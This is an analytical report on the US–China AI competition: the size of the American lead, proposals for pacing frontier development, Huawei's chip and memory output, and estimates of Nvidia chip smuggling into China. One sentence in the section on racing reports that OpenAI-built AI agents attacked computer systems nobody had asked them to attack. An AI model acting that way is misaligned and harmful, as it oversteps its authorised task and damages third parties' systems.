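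Chinese companies have also made their limited compute go further. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. A country that does this can be much closer to the leader in training compute than in total compute. But China's chips are divided among dozens of developers, which limits the size of any one training run. Blablová and Rahman concluded that the chip shortage makes frontier training more expensive for Chinese companies but does not prevent it.

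DeepSeek is the best-known example of efficiency, and its R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. It cost up to 53% less, but 41% more on its worst test.

### How long a slowdown the lead can pay for

If the leader stops completely and the follower does not, an eight-month lead is gone after eight months. Slowing down instead of stopping gains the same eight months in total, however much the leader slows. At half speed, for example, the follower catches up after 16 months. In that time the leader makes eight months' worth of progress, so the work has taken eight months longer than it would have at full speed.

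Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable, used well, could greatly reduce the risks. That is longer than any recent estimate of the American lead. He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the lead. This would be true if China slowed down too, or if tighter export controls lengthened the lead while American companies used it to slow down, but not if American companies slowed down without either.

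Amodei's plan relies on both conditions. It calls for international coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls in place. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answered the worry about China by arguing that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and by endorsing three bills: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. In this version of the strategy, chip controls protect the lead that leaves room for safety work.

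The precautions Amodei has proposed so far would cause delays of much less than a year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A 60-to-90-day waiting period, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, or roughly half of an eight-month lead. The 14-day period that Anthropic is trying out would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would cause a delay of only two or three days. Lifland stresses that these are middle values from very wide ranges.

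Lifland thinks small precautions of this kind will not be enough. He expects it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small, and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, even these critics of the race would depend on the lead, because they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

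Opponents of any slowdown draw the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that a slowdown would help Beijing. But *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility to Amodei's September essay, which also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking tools.

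One reason to expect a unilateral slowdown to last longer than the lead is that a follower that relies on copying has less to copy when the leader slows down. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, Chinese developers would slow as well, though probably by less. This is hard to test before a leader slows down.

### Whether racing uses up the safety time

A lead creates time for safety work only if the leader is willing to use it that way. Anthropic argues that a longer lead makes caution easier, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It also argues that China's poor record on safety testing makes a Chinese lead more dangerous, citing a finding that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

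Critics reply that the effort to get ahead creates the pressure to hurry. American advances give Chinese companies a reason to speed up, and American companies have an excuse to do the same whenever a strong Chinese model appears. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence.

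So far, competition has not prevented all restraint. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But much of this restraint came after AI agents built by OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which Amodei gave as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Having a lead did not make companies slow down until after a serious scare.

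### Whether a lead could be decisive

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War assumes that a year or two of extra progress in AI would become a similar gap in weapons. The leader would have to turn better models into working weapons, tactics and factories before its rival caught up, and then use the advantage while it lasted.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long. He accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he doubts that a marginal advantage in models would produce military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. He also points out a tension in Amodei's argument, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States should expect to control it. The Cairo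 Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the related belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) wins.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any competitor that seemed close to dominance, perhaps by attacking its data centres. If so, the most valuable leads would also be the most likely to provoke sabotage.

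Aschenbrenner's case is strongest for attacks that software can carry out directly. A model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities needs no new factories, and a few months of exclusive access could let one side break into or shut down many of the other's systems. The case is weaker for weapons that must be manufactured. Advocates of the decisive lead usually answer that sufficiently advanced AI would also speed up engineering and manufacturing, but nobody has evidence yet of how quickly that would happen.

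### Whether compute will count for more

The gaps were measured while humans did most AI research, and the strategies' defenders expect compute to matter more from now on. When AI systems do the research, a country's research workforce is roughly the number of copies its compute can run. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage will then compound, producing better algorithms and a lasting lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats AI self-improvement as central to the American debate over technology controls.

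The formula can show how fast such a lead might grow. If the American companies' methods improved sixfold a year and stayed secret, while Chinese methods improved threefold, the effective compute gap would double every year. At the growth rates used above, each doubling adds only about three months to the lead. Quickly extending the lead from eight months to two years would take much faster self-improvement, though some forecasters expect improvement that fast. The improvements would also have to stay secret, and Anthropic itself warns that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their own research.

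A lead of the same length may still be worth more when progress is faster. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model eight months ahead can handle tasks four times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, a model eight months ahead could handle tasks 16 times as long.

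Compute may also matter more because serving users takes chips. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers loses revenue it could spend on more. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. This lower revenue makes it harder for China to keep up even when its models are good.

Open weights partly offset China's chip shortage. A company in Brazil can download a Chinese model and run it on its own Nvidia chips, so the shortage does not limit how far the model spreads. Open models could win many users abroad without earning their developers much money. Anthropic believes Chinese labs are moving away from open release, which would make the labs' own compute matter more.

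The public tests may also understate the American lead, since they compare released models. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview in April, but the public did not get a model of that class until June, as The Decoder reported. A test of public models in May would have missed Mythos Preview. Chinese developers may hold back their best models too, though a company with few chips and little revenue has less to gain by waiting.

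The self-improvement argument creates a difficulty for Amodei's own plan. The American lead would grow fastest if companies used each new model to build the next one as soon as possible, but the waiting period would delay this, and China would not have to wait unless it agreed to.

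## Chinese chipmaking: how much it can produce and what limits it

The size of the American compute advantage depends partly on how many AI chips China can make for itself. Huawei designs most of China's chips. To finish one of its best, it needs processor dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of HBM, which feed them data. Its output therefore cannot exceed the smaller of two numbers:

finished chips = the lesser of (good dies / dies per chip) and (HBM stacks / stacks per chip)

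Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies and eight HBM stacks. Each die covers about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. As an illustration, if Huawei gets 20,000 wafers a month and 40% of the dies work (the yield), it has 640,000 good dies, enough for 320,000 chips. If it has only 400,000 HBM stacks that month, it can finish 50,000 chips and must store the other 540,000 dies. In that case, Huawei could double its output by doubling its HBM supply, but doubling the yield would not increase output.

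Both parts keep well in storage, so a company can also draw on stockpiles for a while. Huawei did this in 2024 and 2025, which makes its recent output a poor guide to what Chinese factories can sustain.

### Processor dies

According to Epoch AI, SMIC has no EUV machines, and its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030.

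Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that it would reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called those figures conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* described a plan to increase 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000.

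Yield is just as uncertain. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited reports of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. Larger dies have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die.

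Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. If 40% of the 910C's dies worked, the formula gives a yield of about 58% for the 950's. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would supply 82 good dies instead of 32. But the 950 performs only about two thirds as many 8-bit operations a second as the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire interpreted this drop in performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

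SMIC is also slow. JPMorgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a packaged Ascend chip, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Most wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 will therefore not become finished chips until 2027.

Even so, dies are probably not Huawei's tightest limit at present. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. At a yield of 12.5%, the middle of the range that IFP cited, SMIC would have to supply about 10,000 wafers a month. That is a sixth of the SemiAnalysis capacity figure for 2026, but half of the lower figure of 20,000. SMIC also has other customers, including the chip designer Cambricon, which hopes to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If the low estimates of both capacity and yield are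 right, dies could be nearly as scarce as memory.

Huawei is building its own factories to ease the load on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cited reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in spring 2026 that two such plants had yet to reach full operation.

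Until recently Huawei relied on TSMC for its Ascend dies. It used another company, Sophgo, as a front to buy about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues counted more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, and expected the stock to run out by the middle of 2026. IFP noted in October 2025 that every Ascend chip known to have been taken apart contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, so China might not yet have mass-produced any on its own. The 950 makes that less likely, because Huawei designed it for SMIC's factories.

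### Memory

The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and began enforcing them on 31 December. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei has used most of its share, and Epoch AI expects the rest to be gone by the end of 2026.

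Huawei will then depend on smuggled HBM and on Chinese suppliers, chiefly the memory maker CXMT. CXMT makes ordinary memory on roughly 250,000 to 300,000 wafers a month. HBM is harder to make, because the factory has to cut vertical holes through each die, fill them with metal and stack the dies without ruining any. CXMT devoted only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Because wafers take about five months to become finished AI chips, much of the HBM capacity that CXMT adds in 2026 will not increase chip output until 2027.

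The Chinese government's requests suggest that memory is the main problem. Patel and colleagues reported that in the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing a chip without HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses a relative of the memory found in phones, which CXMT can make in volume. The chip reads data at 1,600 gigabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C. The lower speed matters less in prefill, the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it reads. Decode, the second stage, when the chip writes the answer, depends on memory bandwidth, as it does on the H20. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it designed for decode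 and training.

The output formula therefore limits only Huawei's chips with HBM. Chips with ordinary memory come on top, though they suit fewer tasks.

### Chinese chipmaking tools

The obvious way for China to escape these limits is to make its own tools. American Affairs described two groups of Chinese toolmakers that compete for money and influence. One is made up of traditional equipment firms, and the other is led by Huawei and has thousands of affiliated companies. Huawei's toolmaker, SiCarrier, copies foreign machines and has raised $2.8 billion.

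Lithography remains the hardest part. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from an Asian studies institute in Slovakia, cited reports that Chinese engineers had partly built EUV prototypes, but judged the prototypes most likely far from reliable. Epoch AI does not expect China's home-grown advanced lithography machines to be ready before 2030. ASML needed many years to get from a prototype that produced EUV light to a machine that could print wafers accurately all day.

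China is closer to independence in packaging, where its companies have decades of experience. Huawei plans to build on this with LogicFolding, its technique for stacking one layer of processor circuits on another to fit more transistors into the same area. US export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year.

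Huawei will first use LogicFolding in phones and does not plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. The delay makes sense because stacking reduces yield, especially for large dies. Epoch AI calculated that if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the large ones.

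### What Huawei will produce in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for 2026 by adding up its sources of memory. In the last column below, a 950 counts as half an H100 and a 910C as 0.8 of one.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
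| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is just under 4% of that, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. More than two fifths of Huawei's compute in the table depends on foreign HBM. Its Chinese-made HBM supports about 120,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

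Epoch AI split that 200-fold gap into two factors. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and it gets about 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, growth at CXMT should cut the first factor to 11, but better Nvidia chips should raise the second to 9. Nvidia's output would then be about 100 times Huawei's output from Chinese HBM.

That 1% is a low estimate because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it would keep making such chips. But AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported in September that Huawei will release a 960PR in the third quarter of 2027. If "PR" again means a chip without HBM, Huawei may intend to keep using ordinary memory.

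More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would substantially raise Huawei's output of AI compute, but Huawei would still make far less than Nvidia. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, and still makes only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. In another, which makes optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 reaches 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

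Most of these figures measure how much arithmetic the chips can do, but memory bandwidth matters more for running models. By that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### How well earlier estimates have held up

Analysts disagree about the number of chips Huawei makes much more than about its small share of the world total.

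| Estimate | Date | Huawei's chips in 2025 | Huawei's chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000, without smuggling |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The SemiAnalysis forecast is the most useful to check because it gave its reasons. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. CXMT would then make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Huawei's output would fall. They were about right on Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI now expects to support 240,000 chips. But Huawei's total output looks likely to be about five times their figure, because the foreign stockpile lasted longer than they expected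 and Huawei made a chip that uses the ordinary memory they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Measured in compute, the total is between three and four times their figure, because the 950 is weaker than the 910C.

Epoch AI's figure has some outside support from a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafers, so any error in those estimates would affect both. Epoch AI also infers the amount of smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, which it calls highly speculative.

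Huawei's statements provide a rough check on the older estimates. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs. If each has 384 chips, the size Huawei has advertised, these systems alone contain at least 384,000 chips. Some of the systems date from 2026, but the Commerce Department's figure for 2025 still looks too low.

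The Institute for Progress (IFP) compiled the range that Feith gave the Senate, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, taking the low end from a SemiAnalysis forecast and the high end from a Bloomberg one. IFP counts five 910Cs as one B300, so the range is about 240,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated 880,000, so IFP's conclusion that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much compute as American companies was probably too low, but only by a few percentage points.

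All these figures leave out other Chinese chip designers. IFP cited an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that together they made about half as many chips as Huawei in 2025. They compete with Huawei for the same wafers and HBM, so some of their growth would reduce Huawei's output.

### Huawei's roadmap against Nvidia's

Huawei has said that each new generation of Ascend will double the computing power of the last. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* listed the specifications that Huawei announced for its chips, and Epoch AI's comparison supplies Nvidia's:

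| Chip | Date | 4-bit operations (thousand trillion a second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 4 | 9,600 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8 | 14,400 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | About 35 | 22,000 |

Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which went on sale in late 2024. It also projects that the gap between the two companies' best chips will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The 17.5 figure matches a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950, but Huawei has since moved up the launch of its next chip, the 960. Slides from April (Huawei, 2026) scheduled the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but AsiaOne reported in September that the first version, the 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter. If Huawei meets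 that date and the chip performs as announced, the gap will be about 9 times for most of 2027, though Huawei may not be able to make many of the chips.

Huawei will have to achieve most of the doubling by putting larger dies, or more of them, in each package. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and the process likely for the 970 is only about 20% denser. Larger or additional dies also raise the chance that a defect ruins the whole package.

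Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei links 384 of its 910C chips in the same way, and its next system will join 8,192 of its 950 chips. At that size Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so distant chips share links that may become congested. The system will work well only if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Larger systems also use more electricity, and Tom's Hardware reported that the 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much as a comparable Nvidia system.

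Clusters are still limited by how many chips Huawei can make. Converge Digest listed a planned cluster of 950s rated at 524 billion billion 8-bit operations a second. At the 950's announced speed, that would take about 524,000 chips, half of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A September press release from Huawei (2026) described clusters of up to one million 960s. A cluster of that size would have more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

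Software widens the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips in practice. McGuire cited DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest nearly 80%. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

### A large share of a small market

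These figures seem to conflict with Huawei's success in China. The Financial Times expected Huawei to take the largest share of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. In the spring, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of that market had "dropped to zero". The research firm TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI servers would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). Chinese chip companies would have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would have the other 23%. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the domestic share of high-end chips alone at nearly 90%.

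Both sets of figures can be right, because they are shares of different totals. Huawei has a large share of the Chinese market because American controls and Chinese customs keep out most of Nvidia's best chips, but a small share of world output because the rest of the world buys far more chips than China does. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia's data centre business earned that much about every ten days in the quarter that ended in October.

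Market share is also a poor measure of the chips Chinese developers can use, since it generally excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Nvidia still had $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in that October quarter, not far below Huawei's average of $3 billion a quarter.

Huawei's market share is growing, but it cannot meet existing demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed a shortage of components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

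### Does denial speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Huang said in the spring that American export policy had "largely backfired". Like ASML's Roger Dassen, he believes export restrictions give Chinese suppliers customers, money and experience.

Part of this is well supported. Huawei began spending heavily on factories only after the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. Chinese developers who push Ascend chips to their limits find faults that Huawei can fix, much as American laboratories helped Nvidia improve its software. Epoch AI thinks this could raise Huawei's real performance faster than its specifications suggest, but believes the process is still at an early stage.

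The usual reply, which Feith gave the Senate, is that China wanted self-reliance anyway. Patel and colleagues agree, and Beijing's rationing of the H200 supports this view. Shortly before Washington allowed H200 sales, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) predicted that Beijing would keep creating demand for Chinese chips whatever American policy was. But IFP also expected Chinese limits on Nvidia imports to be short-lived, and so underestimated how long Beijing would leave its own companies short of compute.

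China had this aim before 2022, but that does not show how fast it would have pursued it. For now, Huawei sells every chip it can make. If Nvidia took some of its customers, Huawei would probably sell just as many chips at lower prices, so American sales would add to China's compute without displacing much domestic output. Huawei would lose some profit that it could have invested, but Chinese chipmakers also have state money, such as the $2 billion that China's main chip investment fund put into CXMT.

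Controls on components and tools also slow production directly, which the argument about lost customers leaves out. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, several times its likely output of all chips. The lack of EUV machines has held back production for longer. After seven years without them, no Chinese factory is known to have a working replacement. China also builds its own versions of tools it can still buy. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a machine for bonding stacked dies in March 2026, although foreign ones remain largely uncontrolled. Its customers may have feared that controls on those were coming too.

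Huang's argument will be stronger later in the decade. If CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects, Huawei will have far more HBM by 2028, and its sales will depend more on whether customers prefer its chips. If Beijing lets its companies buy from Nvidia, Nvidia could then take orders from Huawei, along with some of the revenue and feedback Huawei needs to improve.

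## Smuggling and diversion: routes, evidence and estimates

Huawei cannot make enough chips for China's AI developers, and many of those developers prefer Nvidia's. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Where American law blocks a sale, some buyers get Nvidia chips through diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country barred from having them. Smuggling is the illegal form of diversion.

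### How controlled chips reach China

CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies outside China buy modest quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the other, a front company sets up a real cloud business in a third country, buys large quantities directly from a server builder or chip designer, and re-exports some of them. A cloud business is better cover than a shell because it has an ordinary reason to order thousands of chips and a working data centre to show visitors.

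Diverted chips enter a fairly open market, since Chinese law does not forbid selling them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on press investigations of that market. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, many with only a few dozen chips each. A vendor told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips.

Sellers usually check only the company that places the order, and a new shell company can pass a search of ownership files and sanctions lists because it has no record. Chips may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a data centre company, and each firm checks only its own customer, as in the rental business. Inspections help, but they confirm a server's location only on the day of the visit. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, placed for a Chinese appliance company, that was large enough for Nvidia staff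 to inspect whether the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted.

CNAS adds that chip companies lack the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods. They also have a weaker motive to look hard for diversion, because a seller earns as much from a diverted server as from any other.

### The American prosecutions

Prosecutors have charged small exporters as well as staff of a large server maker. The chip counts and conversions here are Epoch AI's:

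| Case | Charges announced | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 | 126 |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| Supermicro employees | Early 2026 | About 80,000 | 141,000 |

Janford Realtor was a typical shell company. Prosecutors said it did no real estate business, despite its name. Hao Global pleaded guilty, and Epoch AI believes, based on the plea deal, that the company's chips reached China. As of April 2026, courts had not ruled on most of the other allegations.

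The Supermicro case is about 40 times as large as the other three together. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China through brokers. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the buyer had no capacity to use what it ordered. If so, the order should have raised questions, but the people best placed to ask them were allegedly part of the scheme.

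Singapore has brought its own case. In early 2025 it charged three people with fraud over AI servers worth $390 million.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the largest suspected example of the cloud route. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000, mostly of the Blackwell generation, would equal about 111,000 H100s. They could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

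The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Officials and the press disagree about why Commerce stopped its own investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Nvidia's lawyer had intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that prosecutors had asked for the pause, and the two accounts could both be true. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

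BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. In its defence, Nvidia said that it had received no such letter about Megaspeed and that it had stopped selling to the company of its own accord in June 2025 (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Commerce had asked for the sales records a month earlier. Senator Tim Scott has since asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025, which would test Nvidia's account.

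BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. The delay mattered because Nvidia's block bound only Nvidia, while a listing applies to every supplier of goods subject to American export law. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reported that investigations in Singapore and the United States were still open in late November.

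*Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares two written statements Jensen Huang made to Congress. On 1 December he told House committees that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was diverting them, a statement that could be true even if Megaspeed was diverting chips. The change matters legally because liability often depends on what a seller knew or strongly suspected.

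At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, Mollman and Feldman reported. He argued in his written statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling". According to House Republicans' summary of his earlier interview, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. Other Nvidia staff may know, but the summary suggests that he did not follow the checks on a customer that had imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's products.

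### Estimates from known cases

Researchers have no direct count of smuggled chips, so they extrapolate from known cases. CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random plausible values for uncertain inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and calculates a total each time. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a separate check, CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those figures unreliable.

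Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity. The estimate from the export side starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, then adjusts for false reports and for smuggling that nobody detected. A simplified version shows how much depends on the last step. Suppose 190,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China, and 80% of the reporting is accurate. That leaves about 152,000. If investigators and reporters detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the true total is:

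152,000 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000

At a detection rate of 10%, the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be 190,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 from the export side and a slightly wider range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI chose the detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody has measured the rate for chips.

Epoch AI's other estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For example, 75 vendors each selling 2,000 chips annually would sell 150,000 a year. Epoch AI then adds a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000 through the end of 2025, and Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

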